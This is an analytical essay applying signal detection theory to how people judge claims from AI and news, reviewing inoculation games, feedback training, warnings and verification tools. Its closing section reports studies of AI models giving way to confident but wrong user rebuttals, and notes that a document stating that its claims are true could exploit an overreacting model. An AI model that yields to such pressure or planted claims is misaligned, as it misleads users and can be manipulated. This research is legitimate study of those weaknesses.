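But people usually adjust too little. In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, people moved their thresholds in the right direction in every condition, but never far enough to maximize their earnings. In the memory experiments in *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory*, people had strong reasons to avoid one kind of error and little or no memory to go on. They still made that error at least a quarter of the time on average, even when they got feedback after every trial, with a reprimand for that error. Most people preferred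 using whatever impression they had, including information they knew was useless, to following a simple rule.

Adjusting too little to a reliable AI lowers accuracy slightly, but it helps if the AI later becomes unreliable. If people with a d′ of 1 moved their threshold only halfway to the best one for the reliable AI, stopping at −1.10, their accuracy would be 88% instead of 90%. If the AI then became wrong half the time, they would still be right 61% of the time instead of 52%.

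### Raising discernment

Discernment is the most robust target because improving it helps however the AI behaves. In the example, people with a d′ of 2 are right 72% of the time after the AI deteriorates, even if they don't notice the change. People with a d′ of 1 are right less often, even after resetting their threshold perfectly.

*AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (Kubsch, 2026) gives another reason to direct interventions at people. No teacher or regulator can design every system that a student will meet, so a trustworthy classroom tutor is a "walled garden" that stops protecting students when they leave, whereas a habit of evaluating claims stays with them. People also can't hand the evaluation to another AI, because they would then have to decide whether to believe that AI.

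Discernment depends on knowledge. Kubsch gives the example of a student who asks why a ball bounces a little lower each time. An AI replies that gravity does negative work on the ball as it rises and so dissipates some of its energy. The terminology is correct but the answer is wrong, because the ball regains that energy on the way down. A student who knows no physics cannot check the answer. Another student may know enough to sense that something is wrong but accept the answer because it is worded confidently. Kubsch treats the first student's problem as one of sensitivity (d′) and the second's as one of the criterion (c). More physics lessons would help the first student but not necessarily the second.

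Kubsch holds that once people have adequate knowledge, their willingness to act on such doubts is what limits how much they gain from AI. This remains a hypothesis because, as Kubsch acknowledges, existing studies show that people learn less when they hand the work to AI, but none has measured this willingness or tested whether it predicts who catches an error that AI states confidently.

Another objection, this one of principle, is that asking users to protect themselves can excuse the companies whose commercial incentives produced the persuasive wording. Kubsch accepts the diagnosis but replies that education cannot change how companies train their models, and that better regulation and better judgement complement each other. The reply is fair, but it does not address inequality. People with less knowledge have the least to check claims against, so a policy that relied on discernment alone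 would protect them least. For this reason, Kubsch expects uniform use of AI in classrooms to widen the gap between well-prepared and poorly prepared students.

### Raising the threshold

A one-sentence warning can make people more doubtful, while teaching them enough to tell true claims from false ones takes years. But more doubtful people also reject more true claims. In the example, moving people from the best threshold for the reliable AI to a neutral one would prevent 65 false beliefs but also 275 true ones. That is worthwhile only if holding a false belief does more than about four times as much harm as missing a true one.

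Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, make the same point about news. They estimate that misinformation makes up about 5% of the news people see online in the United States and Europe. In their simulation, people accept 60% of reliable news and 30% of misinformation, and the score is accepted reliable news minus accepted misinformation, each as a share of all news. Their main result is that raising acceptance of reliable news by one percentage point does as much good as ending acceptance of misinformation.

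That slightly overstates the case. If misinformation is 5% of news and people accept 30% of it, ending that acceptance adds 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 points to the score, while each additional point of acceptance of reliable news adds 0.95. Acceptance of reliable news therefore has to rise by about 1.6 points to match the gain, and one point is enough only if misinformation is below about 3% of news. The conclusion still holds, and it agrees with Pfänder and Altay, who see more room for improvement in accepting true news than in rejecting false news.

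One objection is that some falsehoods do far more harm than a typical truth does good. Acerbi and colleagues reply that for every falsehood there could be a truth that counters it, so accepting that truth is worth as much as avoiding the falsehood. But the countering truth helps only people who come across it, and someone who has just read a wrong drug dose may not. The cost ratio in β* should therefore be set case by case, to reflect the relative harm of accepting a falsehood and rejecting a truth.

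Error rates also vary a great deal between tasks. Kubsch cites one check that found 44.5% of the references in AI-drafted research proposals were fabricated when the model had no access to the literature, and an audit in which physicians judged 5% to 13% of chatbots' answers to patients' questions unsafe. If wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting an answer are equally harmful and d′ is 1, c* is only −0.22 at a 44.5% error rate, which is close to neutral. A general warning that "AI makes mistakes" raises the threshold for every task, including those where the AI is nearly always right. A warning about references would raise it for a task where more doubt is useful.

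The formula allows only two responses to a claim, believing it or rejecting it. Often people can also look the claim up, and then those who doubt a true claim spend a few minutes checking it instead of missing the truth. That makes doubt less harmful and justifies a higher threshold, provided that people do check and have a reliable source.

### Making the model more truthful

Reducing the AI's errors doesn't require its users to change. If the AI in the example became right 95% of the time instead of 90%, and people with a d′ of 1 kept their threshold, they would believe 48 false claims in every 1,000 instead of 96. Their total errors, including true claims they rejected, would fall from 99 to 51. Doubling their discernment instead would leave 70 errors, even with a perfectly adjusted threshold. Reducing the AI's errors can also be easy. For example, instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate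 arguments more than halved the effect of its case for conspiracy theories.

The drawback of making the AI more reliable is that users depend on it more. As it improves, the best threshold for its users shifts further toward accepting its claims, so they catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. At the best threshold, a person with a d′ of 1 rejects about 4.5% of the AI's false claims when it is 90% reliable, but only 0.7% when it is 95% reliable, by which point the user is hardly a check on the AI. Even if every statement is accurate, a selective argument can still mislead people, and a more truthful model doesn't help those who switch to a different one.

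Users' dependence on an AI matters if the AI is likely enough to get worse without anyone noticing. For example, users with a d′ of 1 and a c of −2.20 make 51 errors per 1,000 claims when their AI is right 95% of the time. Users with a d′ of 2 and a c of −1.10 make 70 when theirs is right 90% of the time. If half of each AI's claims became false and nobody noticed, the first group would make 479 errors per 1,000 and the second 279. The second group, which has better discernment, would therefore make fewer errors overall if such lapses affected more than about 9% of the claims people meet.

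This comparison favors discernment, because doubling d′ is hard. Human-written fact-checks shown beside the headlines raised it only from about 1.05 to 1.6. Still, the comparison shows why a more truthful model protects better against ordinary mistakes, while better discernment protects better against a model that someone has tampered with or that has deteriorated unnoticed. A third option is to stop asking people to judge the AI's advice, as in the tie-breaking method of Berger and colleagues.

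### Giving feedback so that the threshold can follow

If credulity is reasonable towards a reliable AI and dangerous towards an unreliable one, the best intervention may be to tell people whether their AI is reliable. Feedback does this and leaves people to set their own threshold. In their first experiment, Jones and colleagues revealed the right answer after each conversation. Participants sided with an adviser that was always right in 80% of disagreements in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. When the adviser was always wrong, the rate fell from 56% to 35%.

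But people can only get feedback on an adviser's past answers. In the fifth conversation, some advisers with a perfect record argued for a wrong answer to a question the person was unsure about, and they succeeded 96% of the time. There were only 24 such conversations, so the exact figure is uncertain, but it is close to the third row of the table, in which people believe about 96% of false claims after a reliable AI changes.

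The more good experience people have had with an AI, the more slowly they could recover when it gets worse. A standard model of learning treats a person's starting belief as if it came from earlier observations. Suppose someone with a d′ of 1 has seen the equivalent of 10 answers, 9 of them right, when the AI starts being wrong half the time. After 10 more answers with feedback, they should estimate its reliability at 14/20, or 70%. Using the best threshold for that estimate, they would be right 64% of the time, which is most of the way from 52% back to 69%. Someone with the equivalent of 100 earlier answers, 90 of them right, would still estimate its reliability at 86% and would be right only 54% of the time. A long good record is a reason to trust an AI, but it also makes people slower to discover that something has gone wrong. Telling people that the AI has a new version might help, because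 they could then give less weight to its old record.

People may also learn less from feedback than this model assumes. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 trials, they learned whether the AI had been right and rated how likely it was to be right in future, from 0 to 100. The rating did not change in 67.3% of cases. On average, ratings changed about half as much as the learning model predicts, but when they did change, they changed by almost the full amount predicted.

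A sensible person would leave some of these ratings unchanged. If someone starts with a belief of 90% that carries the weight of 10 earlier answers, a success should raise their rating by less than one point, which is easy to round away, while a failure should lower it by about eight points. Biswas and colleagues found that ratings moved more often when the outcome was more surprising, and they caution that an unchanged rating might hide a small change of mind. The result gives reason to doubt that every piece of feedback registers, but it isn't evidence that people ignore feedback.

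The larger obstacle is that feedback is often missing. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of advice about diet or money may take a long time to appear. A failed job application has many possible causes besides bad advice, and some historical and political questions are never settled. Feedback is therefore most promising where somebody can check a sample of the AI's answers and publish the error rate for that kind of task.

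### Matching the intervention to the cause of error

Gawronski and colleagues argue in their signal-detection framework that researchers should find out why people accept falsehoods before designing a remedy. They name three immediate causes: poor discernment, a low overall threshold for accepting claims, and myside bias. Other influences, such as digital literacy, work through one of these. The causes can vary separately, so a remedy for one may do nothing about another. For example, people who are more confident in their own beliefs show more myside bias but no difference in discernment. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026), a later review, adds a second level of analysis that covers the psychological factors determining each cause.

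The same people may need different interventions for different decisions. As noted earlier, they barely distinguish true claims from false ones when deciding what to share, but in one study of political information they were much more reluctant to share a claim than to believe it. Gawronski and colleagues conclude that poor discernment is the greater problem for sharing, while a low threshold for accepting claims is the greater problem for belief.

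One proposal is to test first whether an intervention reduces acceptance of false information, and then whether it changed discernment, the acceptance threshold or myside bias. An intervention should never make discernment worse, whichever component it targets, but it need not improve discernment to be worthwhile, because reducing myside bias can also reduce false beliefs.

The framework is a good guide to diagnosis, but it needs the best-threshold rule to determine when a low threshold is a problem. For someone with a d′ of 1, a c of −1 is too credulous for a source that is right half the time and too suspicious for one that is right 90% of the time. The first test also ignores how reliable the source is. An intervention that moved people from a neutral threshold to the best one for the more reliable source would fail, because they would believe 96 of every 100 false claims instead of 31,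 even though their overall accuracy would rise from 69% to 90%. A better first test is whether the intervention reduces the total harm from believing false claims and rejecting true ones, at the base rate people face.

### Myside bias as a target

The imaginary partisan reader from earlier has a d′ of 1.28 for all claims, but a threshold of −0.64 for congenial ones and +0.64 for uncongenial ones. If half of all claims are true, this reader is right 70% of the time. A neutral threshold for both kinds would raise that to only 74%.

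The bias matters much more with a mostly reliable source. If 90% of an AI's claims on each side are true, the same reader is right about 86% of the congenial claims but 54% of the uncongenial ones. Nearly all the avoidable loss comes from rejecting uncongenial truths. A general warning would make this worse. The useful change would be to lower the threshold for accepting uncongenial claims alone.

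The rule allows different thresholds when base rates differ. The reader's two thresholds would be exactly right if 69% of the congenial claims they met were true and 31% of the uncongenial ones were. Someone with well-founded views might face those base rates with a poor source, but different thresholds are hard to justify for an AI that is equally accurate about both sides. Publishing the AI's accuracy separately for claims that favour each side would give partisans a reason to bring their thresholds together.

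An intervention meant to change another component can also accidentally increase myside bias if people apply their new doubt mainly to claims they dislike. Gawronski and colleagues raise this possibility for games that teach players to spot manipulation. The published studies of those games can't rule it out because they did not vary whether the claims agreed with the players' views.

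## Testing whether training and warnings improve discernment

Games that teach players to spot manipulation are the best-known attempt to improve discernment, but researchers still disagree about whether they work. The games' developers first reported success. Later analyses, some using the same data, found that the games mainly made people more doubtful, but the largest analysis so far found that they do improve discernment.

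### From early success to a reanalysis

The games are based on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the 1960s. The theory compares persuasion to infection and predicts that a weakened dose of a misleading argument, together with a warning and a refutation, will help people resist stronger doses later. In *Bad News*, players spend about 15 minutes building a fake news business using six techniques, such as impersonation, emotional language and conspiracy theories. *Go Viral!* takes about five minutes and covers three techniques common in misinformation about COVID-19. People have played *Bad News* more than a million times, and the UK Cabinet Office and the World Health Organization have backed *Go Viral!*.

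In 2019 Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden reported that people rated each fake post as less reliable after playing the game *Bad News*, by at least 0.30 standard deviations, while ratings of real posts changed by at most 0.04. Basol and colleagues (2020) compared the game with Tetris and found a similar drop for fake posts. They had participants rate 18 fake posts and three real ones but did not report the ratings of the real ones.

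In their reanalysis of the raw data, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used AUC for discernment and an index called B″D for response bias:

B″D = [(1 − H)(1 − F) − H · F] / [(1 − H)(1 − F) + H · F]

It runs from −1 to +1 and, like c, is positive when people lean towards doubt. Unlike c, it doesn't assume bell curves. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham calculated it at each threshold on the seven-point scale and averaged the results. Four of the experiments they reanalysed had a control group, and the table gives the changes from before to after in each of those experiments.

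| Experiment | AUC, game | AUC, control | B″D, game | B″D, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basol and colleagues (2020), *Bad News* | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.17 | +0.04 |
| Maertens and colleagues (2021), first experiment, *Bad News* | 0.00 | −0.01 | +0.30 | +0.07 |
| Maertens and colleagues (2021), second experiment, *Bad News* | +0.03 | 0.00 | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| Basol and colleagues (2021), second study, *Go Viral!* | +0.03 | +0.02 | +0.16 | +0.03 |

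Every row shows a clear shift towards doubt. Discernment barely moved, and the increase was statistically reliable only in the *Go Viral!* study, where the control group's increase was also reliable. Still, all four AUC differences between game and control favour the game, by 0.01 to 0.03. Rounding could account for some of that, but a very small benefit would produce similar differences.

The large 2019 dataset was an exception. AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.91, far more than chance would explain. But the dataset had no control group, and Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point out in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game* that ratings of its two real posts were already close to the top of the scale. If people are certain of the true items, growing doubt will mostly affect their ratings of the false ones, which looks like better discernment.

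### Replications

*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports four coordinated replications with 353 psychology students in Canada. Four student teams each wrote or adapted 24 false tweets and 8 true ones, and participants rated them before and after playing either *Bad News* or Tetris. All four teams reproduced the original finding that belief in false tweets falls after playing *Bad News*. But belief in true tweets fell almost as much, by 0.51 standard deviations compared with 0.58 for false tweets. AUC did not change, while B″D clearly rose.

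One team did find a larger drop in belief for false tweets than for true ones, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The combined data could also have missed a real benefit. Graham and colleagues calculated that if the game had lowered belief in false tweets by the amount they saw and had not changed belief in true tweets, their main test would have had only about an even chance of detecting the difference. A separate Bayesian comparison of AUC after the two games favoured no difference by about eight to one, which is moderate evidence. The study has much stronger evidence of harm. Players became more doubtful even about true tweets they had correctly rated as probably true beforehand.

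In contrast, Iyengar and colleagues (2023) tested 1,002 people in India and found a marked improvement in discernment after they played *Bad News* (0.45 standard deviations by AUC). However, everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it, so the second set may simply have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the test with 150 Indian participants, swapping the order of the sets for about half of them, and found no reliable change in discernment or bias. Their study had a 95% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.30 standard deviations, so it should have detected an effect as large as the original, but it could have missed a much smaller one.

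### Two large analyses that disagree

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They concluded that inoculation games and videos both consistently help people tell reliable news from unreliable news, and that neither increases response bias. Van der Linden, a co-author, helped create *Bad News*.

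*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a network meta-analysis of 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. ("Prebunking" means any intervention people receive before they see misinformation.) A network meta-analysis can compare two interventions that were never tested against each other if both were tested against a common alternative, such as no treatment. Inoculation and media literacy training made people's thresholds stricter but did not improve their discernment. Paying people for correct answers was the only intervention that improved discernment without changing the threshold. That result suggests that these tests partly measure effort, since paying people does not teach them how to recognise falsehoods.

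Both analyses are very large, so sample size can't explain why they disagree, but it may explain why Simchon and colleagues found an improvement that smaller studies had missed. Near an AUC of 0.80, a gain of 0.01 equals about 0.05 in d′. If 37,000 people in two equal groups each judged five true and five false items, the standard error of the difference in d′ would be roughly 0.01, ignoring differences between studies. An effect too small to detect in an experiment with 150 people would then be clear. So "consistently improves" and "no significant improvement" can both accurately describe the same small benefit.

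This doesn't account for the bias results. The games in the earlier table moved B″D much more than AUC, and that movement should have been clearer in a larger analysis. Experiments with opposite effects may have cancelled out, since some later versions of the games made players more trusting. The mix of items may also explain the difference. Graham and colleagues note that in one earlier study *Bad News* raised ratings of true items when the test had equal numbers of true and false items, but not when most were false. People who notice that most of the posts are fake have good reason to become stricter, and a game about fake news may encourage them to notice.

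The choice of studies matters too. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, accepts that the analysis by Simchon and colleagues is rigorous but points out that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. Adding more experiments would not dilute a flaw they all share. For example, the false items might carry clear but unrealistic signs of being false. Players who learned to spot those signs would improve on the test but gain little elsewhere. The objection has some force because *Bad News* teaches six techniques and its developers often wrote false posts to illustrate them. It applies less well to the contrast with Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, who found mainly doubt using data from the same group.

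Differences in statistical method probably contribute as well. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham calculated an AUC for each person and tested each dataset separately, which is cautious but imprecise when a person has rated only two or three true items. Simchon and colleagues used a multilevel model, which can extract more information from sparse data. The type of intervention explains less, because Simchon and colleagues reported the same result for games as for videos.

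On this evidence, *Bad News* in its original form makes players more doubtful of both true and false posts, and any improvement in discernment is small. The evidence for videos is more promising, but it comes from tests by the people who developed the approach. It would help a great deal if both camps ran their models on one agreed set of experiments.

### Whether the added doubt matters

In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), including Roozenbeek and van der Linden, think critics have exaggerated the danger that these games make people distrust true news. They argue that someone whose rating of a true headline falls from 6.5 to 6 out of 7 after a game has hardly come to distrust it. They also cite British research that found lower COVID-19 vaccine uptake in regions more susceptible to fake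 news, but no such link between uptake and belief in real news.

The first argument also undermines the early evidence for the games, which consisted of shifts of about half a point on a seven-point scale. If a shift of that size is trivial for a true headline, it is equally trivial for a false one. Most true items also don't start as high as 6.5. In the replications by Graham and colleagues, about two-thirds of the true tweets had average ratings in the ambiguous middle of the scale, where a small shift could turn belief into disbelief. The vaccine finding is more relevant, but it is a correlation between regions, so it can't show what happens when a game changes someone's beliefs. Leder and colleagues have a stronger case when they say there is no evidence that these games destroy trust in true information generally.

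### Practice with feedback

A better solution was to add practice with feedback after the game. In two randomized experiments with about 500 participants in total, everyone played *Bad News* and then rated a new set of posts. Some people learned after each post whether they had judged it correctly. A week later, everyone rated the posts they had seen before the game, which were different from the practice posts. People who had received feedback rated the false posts lower and the real posts higher than those who had not.

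The first of these experiments praised people only for ratings near the ends of the scale, so some may have learned to give extreme answers. As an earlier section showed, extreme answers can widen the difference between average ratings without any gain in discernment. The second experiment tested the parts of the training separately and found that feedback alone, telling people whether they were right, still helped with both kinds of post. Adding an exercise in naming the manipulation technique made feedback less effective against false posts, perhaps because it distracted people from judging reliability. This result fits poorly with inoculation theory, which attributes the benefit of training to learning to recognise the technique.

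Four more studies took place inside the live games, including *Harmony Square*, where players disrupt a peaceful town. Two of these studies compared a version of the game with feedback to one without. The figures are average changes on a seven-point reliability scale.

| Version | False posts | Real posts | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmony Square* without feedback | −0.38 | −0.36 | +0.02 |
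| *Harmony Square* with feedback | −0.19 | +0.77 | +0.96 |
| *Bad News* without feedback | −0.37 | −0.27 | +0.10 |
| *Bad News* with feedback | −0.26 | +0.20 | +0.46 |

Players came to doubt all posts roughly equally without feedback, but believed the real posts more than before when they received it. The feedback included a warning against excessive doubt whenever a player called a genuine headline misleading, which may be why the gains were largest for real posts.

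The size of the benefit depends on the measure. For *Bad News* with feedback, the gap between average ratings grew by 0.30 standard deviations, but AUC rose by only 0.06. For *Harmony Square*, the figures were 0.57 and 0.39. Noise may explain part of this discrepancy, because an AUC based on eight posts is crude and noise shrinks standardized effects. In a third study, AUC did not reliably improve. These in-game studies also compared players from different months instead of assigning them at random, and showed the same posts before and after.

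The network meta-analysis found no significant effect of feedback on either discernment or the threshold. This may conflict less than it seems with the results of Leder and colleagues, who always gave feedback after a game and mostly compared it with the game alone. Some of the benefit of feedback could therefore come from undoing doubt that the game had caused. They acknowledge that they never tested feedback by itself. For now, the evidence supports adding feedback to these games but doesn't show how much of the game is necessary. Practice with feedback probably improves discernment on similar posts for at least a week.

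### Teaching people about generative AI

Public warnings about AI usually just tell people that a machine can now fake almost anything, without including a game or practice exercise. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) tested such a message on 897 Canadian adults. One group watched a two-minute video about using ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to invent a news story in which Vladimir Putin is convicted of war crimes. A second group saw how the same tools could produce a poem and a picture of a car made of potatoes. A third group saw no video. Everyone then looked at four genuine news items and four AI-generated false ones, each with a headline and an image, and said whether each event had happened.

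Tulin and colleagues give c the opposite sign from the one used here, so the table reverses it.

| Group | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| No video | 0.12 | +0.07 |
| Video about art | about 0.2 | +0.19 |
| Video about disinformation | 0.14 | +0.22 |

(The paper prints a d′ of 0.52 for the art group, but with an interval of 0.03 to 0.38, so 0.52 is probably a misprint.)

The disinformation video had no noticeable effect on discernment. Compared with no video, it raised d′ by 0.02 (interval roughly −0.19 to 0.23, calculated from the published figures). Whether it made people more doubtful depends on the analysis. In a regression on individual answers, people who had seen the video had 1.16 times the odds of calling an item fake (p = 0.019), which means they were about four percentage points more likely to do so. But when Tulin and colleagues calculated c for each person and compared the three groups,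 the differences were not significant (p = 0.117).

Both analyses have weaknesses. The regression treated a person's eight answers as if they came from eight people, which makes chance differences look more reliable than they are. The individual values of c came from only four items of each kind, with rates of 0 and 1 changed to 0.01 and 0.99. With that change, going from three correct answers to four moves z from 0.67 to 2.33, so a single answer can change a person's score a lot. A multilevel model like the one described earlier would avoid both problems. Until someone runs it, the extra doubt is likely but not certain. Many viewers of the disinformation video did write that it had scared them or that they no longer knew what to believe.

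Telling people what to look for seems to work better than the video, which only gave them a reason to doubt. In *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, a preregistered experiment, people read detailed tips for spotting AI-generated images, general tips on misinformation, or no tips. Both kinds of tips lowered belief in false items with AI-generated images, but the detailed tips improved discernment between true and false headlines more. Detailed tips will need regular updating because the flaws that now reveal AI-generated images may disappear.

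The Debrief's *AI-generated content* describes a study in which labeling individual items as AI-generated could make false information more believable and true information less believable. The researchers suggest that some readers take "made by AI" as a sign of objectivity. Such a label would reduce discernment even if average belief stayed the same, so a test that measured only average belief would miss the harm.

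### Chatty chatbots and verification buttons

Another approach is to let people check an answer while they read it. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar asked 477 people to try what they believed was a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question and received an incorrect answer, written in either a more or a less conversational style. Some people saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had to click a verification button before continuing, some could choose whether to click one, and the rest had no button.

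People found the false answers more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and lack human judgement. The chatbot claimed, for example, that ginger is a better cancer treatment than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). The warning icon did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked to verify, and nearly half of those who had the choice did so.

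The people who chose to click may already have been more sceptical, so the compulsory button is a fairer test. But the assistant gave only wrong answers, so the experiment can't show whether a conversational style makes people more credulous in general or worse at telling good answers from bad.

The lack of right answers also makes the encouraging results on verification hard to interpret. Suppose people believe 80% of a chatbot's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, and a button for checking answers cuts belief in the wrong ones to 40%. If the button also confirms the right answers, belief in those might rise to 90%. Then d′ would climb from 0.59 to 1.53 while c hardly changed. If checking instead made people wary of everything, belief in right answers might fall to 64%. Then d′ would stay at about 0.6 and c would go from −0.55 to −0.05. An experiment with only wrong answers would show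 the same 20-point drop in belief in both cases.

There is reason to hope for the first outcome, because a tool that looks for supporting evidence should find more of it for correct answers. But a button that opened an empty page might also reduce belief in false answers. A follow-up study should include accurate answers and a button that reveals nothing useful.

### A procedure for evaluating a label, tutorial or course

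The procedure below adds to the general study design given earlier and applies to anything meant to make people better judges of AI or news.

1. **Set the standard for success in advance.** Write down whether the intervention should raise d′, move c or both, and the smallest change that would justify using it. A course that promises better judgement has failed if only c moves.

2. **Test items that break the rule people have learned.** Alongside typical cases, include true posts in emotional language and false ones in a calm, neutral tone. A person who has only learned to distrust emotional language will get these wrong. For a tutorial about AI-generated images, include real photographs that look artificial.

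3. **Put warning labels on right answers as well as wrong ones.** If the real label will appear on every answer, so should the one in the test. If it will appear only where software suspects an error, reproduce the software's mistakes and report how often it was right.

4. **Give the control group something equally long to do.** Tetris serves this purpose for games. For feedback, the best comparison is the same practice without the answers, plus a group that does no practice at all.

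5. **Report the changes in d′ and c with their intervals, and the change in belief in true items in percentage points.** The last figure needs a line of its own because a gain in d′ can conceal a costly loss.

6. **Test again after several weeks, with new items.** Leder and colleagues cite evidence that rating posts straight after a game strengthens memory of the lesson, and that the effect fades quickly without it. A random half of participants should therefore skip the immediate test. Otherwise the delayed result will describe the course plus an extra practice session that most users would never have.

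Measuring later can make an intervention look more or less effective. The network meta-analysis found that discernment improved only after three to four weeks, when thresholds also became stricter. But in the month-long study by Rani and colleagues, the gains lasted only while the chatbot was helping.

A hypothetical course on checking chatbots' answers shows how to read the results. The last two columns give figures for a user who sees 1,000 answers, 900 of them correct.

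| Group | Right answers believed | Wrong answers believed | d′ | c | Extra right answers rejected | Wrong beliefs avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 | – | – |
| Straight after the course | 62% | 20% | 1.15 | +0.27 | 72 | 10 |
| Four weeks later | 68% | 27% | 1.08 | +0.07 | 18 | 3 |

The course cuts belief in wrong answers by a third and raises d′ slightly. But immediately afterwards, people reject about seven more right answers for every wrong one they avoid believing, and four weeks later the ratio is still six to one. The course would be worth running only where believing a wrong answer does more than about seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

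## Measuring discernment and credulity in AI models

AI models also read claims from users, web pages, documents and other AI systems, and false claims can mislead them. The same measures apply. When a user disputes a model's answer, for example, the signal is "the user is right" and the response is "the model gives way". *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models gave way less often when their first answer had been correct, which shows some discernment. But casual, confident rebuttals succeeded 84.5% of the time and led to both good and bad changes.

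In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), the small model Llama-3.1-8B accepted 98.74% of valid corrections and the larger GPT-4o accepted 85.32%. These hit rates alone can't show whether the small model is better at recognising valid corrections or accepts almost anything, so the benchmark also tests resistance to misinformation. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies signal detection theory to actions, counting an action as a hit when the model should have acted and as a false alarm when it should not have.

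### Log-odds instead of ratings

Researchers don't have to ask a model for a confidence rating. With open models they can read the probability of each possible next word and compare two answers directly:

log-odds = ln[P("true") / P("false")]

The model favours "true" when a claim's score is above zero. Because the scores are finely graded, researchers can draw a full ROC curve. If the scores for true and false claims are normally distributed with equal spread, d′ = √2 · z(AUC).

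In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) used this method to study post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor (a base model) into an assistant. Six open models, each tested before and after post-training, judged whether a human or an AI had written German texts. In 23 of 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer for more than 95% of the texts. In those conditions, yes-or-no answers would have been almost useless for measuring discernment, but the log-odds still ranked the texts.

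The ranking was often backwards. After post-training, Qwen3 8B had a d′ of −1.01 on newspaper articles, meaning it leaned more towards "AI" for the human-written ones than for the AI-written ones. Response bias can't cause this, because it moves the scores of all texts equally.

Laubrock also used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. The probes separated human from AI texts well in every model, with a median d′ of 1.35 for short chat messages and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The models' internal activity therefore contained the information, but their answers made little use of it. Post-training lowered the d′ of the answers by 0.34 on average (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56). It had the opposite effect on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", where one model's d′ rose from −0.88 to the highest value the test could measure.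 The probes were at that maximum both before and after post-training.

A small amount of training could also change the models' answers. Laubrock further trained one base model on about 2,000 correctly labelled news articles, and its d′ on new articles reached 4.28, compared with 0.13 after training on random labels. But its d′ on chat messages was −0.58, because some signs of AI authorship in news are signs of human authorship in chats. A test on news alone would have greatly overstated what the model had learned.

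### Moving the threshold with a prompt

According to signal detection theory, telling a judge how common a signal is should change the judge's response bias (c) but not their ability to distinguish signal from noise (d′). Laubrock tested this by adding a sentence that stated what share of the texts were AI-written. Across 72 comparisons, raising the stated share from 20% to 80% changed c by an average of 1.19 and d′ by an average of 0.14, and the changes in d′ had no consistent direction. In the 14 comparisons where the model's answers varied enough for c to move freely, c shifted reliably in all 14 and d′ in three.

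d′ stayed roughly fixed, although its change of 0.14 is not negligible beside a post-training effect of 0.34. Swapping the order of the two answer options moved c by 0.78. One base model called 89% of the chat messages AI-written with one order and none of them with the other. A value of c therefore describes a model only with a particular prompt.

Changing the stated share also shows how strongly a model weighs a base rate. Raising it from 20% to 80% changes the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, so an ideal judge's odds should rise 16-fold for every text, or by ln 16 = 2.77 in log-odds. The base models' log-odds rose by only 0.18 to 1.40, a 1.2-fold to 4-fold increase in the odds. After post-training, five of the six models overreacted, with log-odds rising by 3.67 to 10.93, a 39-fold to 56,000-fold increase in the odds.

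Part of this overreaction occurs because post-trained models gave more extreme log-odds to everything. Wording also mattered. Naming the human share first reduced one model's shift from 10.65 to 5.61. People, by contrast, usually adjust too little to base rates, so findings about human thresholds may not carry over to assistants. A model that overreacts might also be easy to exploit, since a document could state that nearly all its claims are true.

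Prompting a model to be cautious is a less dependable way to move its threshold. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) gave two models prompts that encouraged either liberal or conservative answering. The conservative prompt changed the threshold, c, by at most 0.11, but it made the models refuse 8% to 11% of questions and slightly lowered their discernment.

### Why temperature is not a threshold

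Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word. It resembles a threshold because it changes how evidence turns into answers without changing the evidence. Cacioli tested this analogy by having three small models each answer 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for 168,000 trials in total. The signal was that the answer was correct, and the evidence was the average log-probability the model gave to the words in its answer.

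Raising the temperature changed both c and AUC, whereas a shift in threshold alone would have left AUC the same. In one base model, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 moved c from −2.51 to −1.43 and raised AUC from 0.75 to 0.86, but the share of correct answers fell from 59.2% to 33.6%.

The model had not become more knowledgeable. Raising its temperature changes the answers it writes and then judges, whereas a person who adopts a stricter threshold still judges the same headlines. Many of the extra wrong answers may have been so far off that they were easy to tell from correct ones. To compare discernment fairly, researchers should keep the temperature fixed or have the model score texts someone else wrote.

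Cacioli also found that the curve for correct answers was wider than the curve for incorrect answers in all 42 conditions. The simple formula for d′ assumes equal widths, so it is risky for models, and AUC is safer. The choice of measure can affect the conclusion. Cacioli reports that Llama 3 had similar sensitivity with and without instruction tuning when measured with a version of d′ that allows for unequal widths, but its AUC was 0.77 with tuning and 0.84 without.

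### Warnings and credibility ratings

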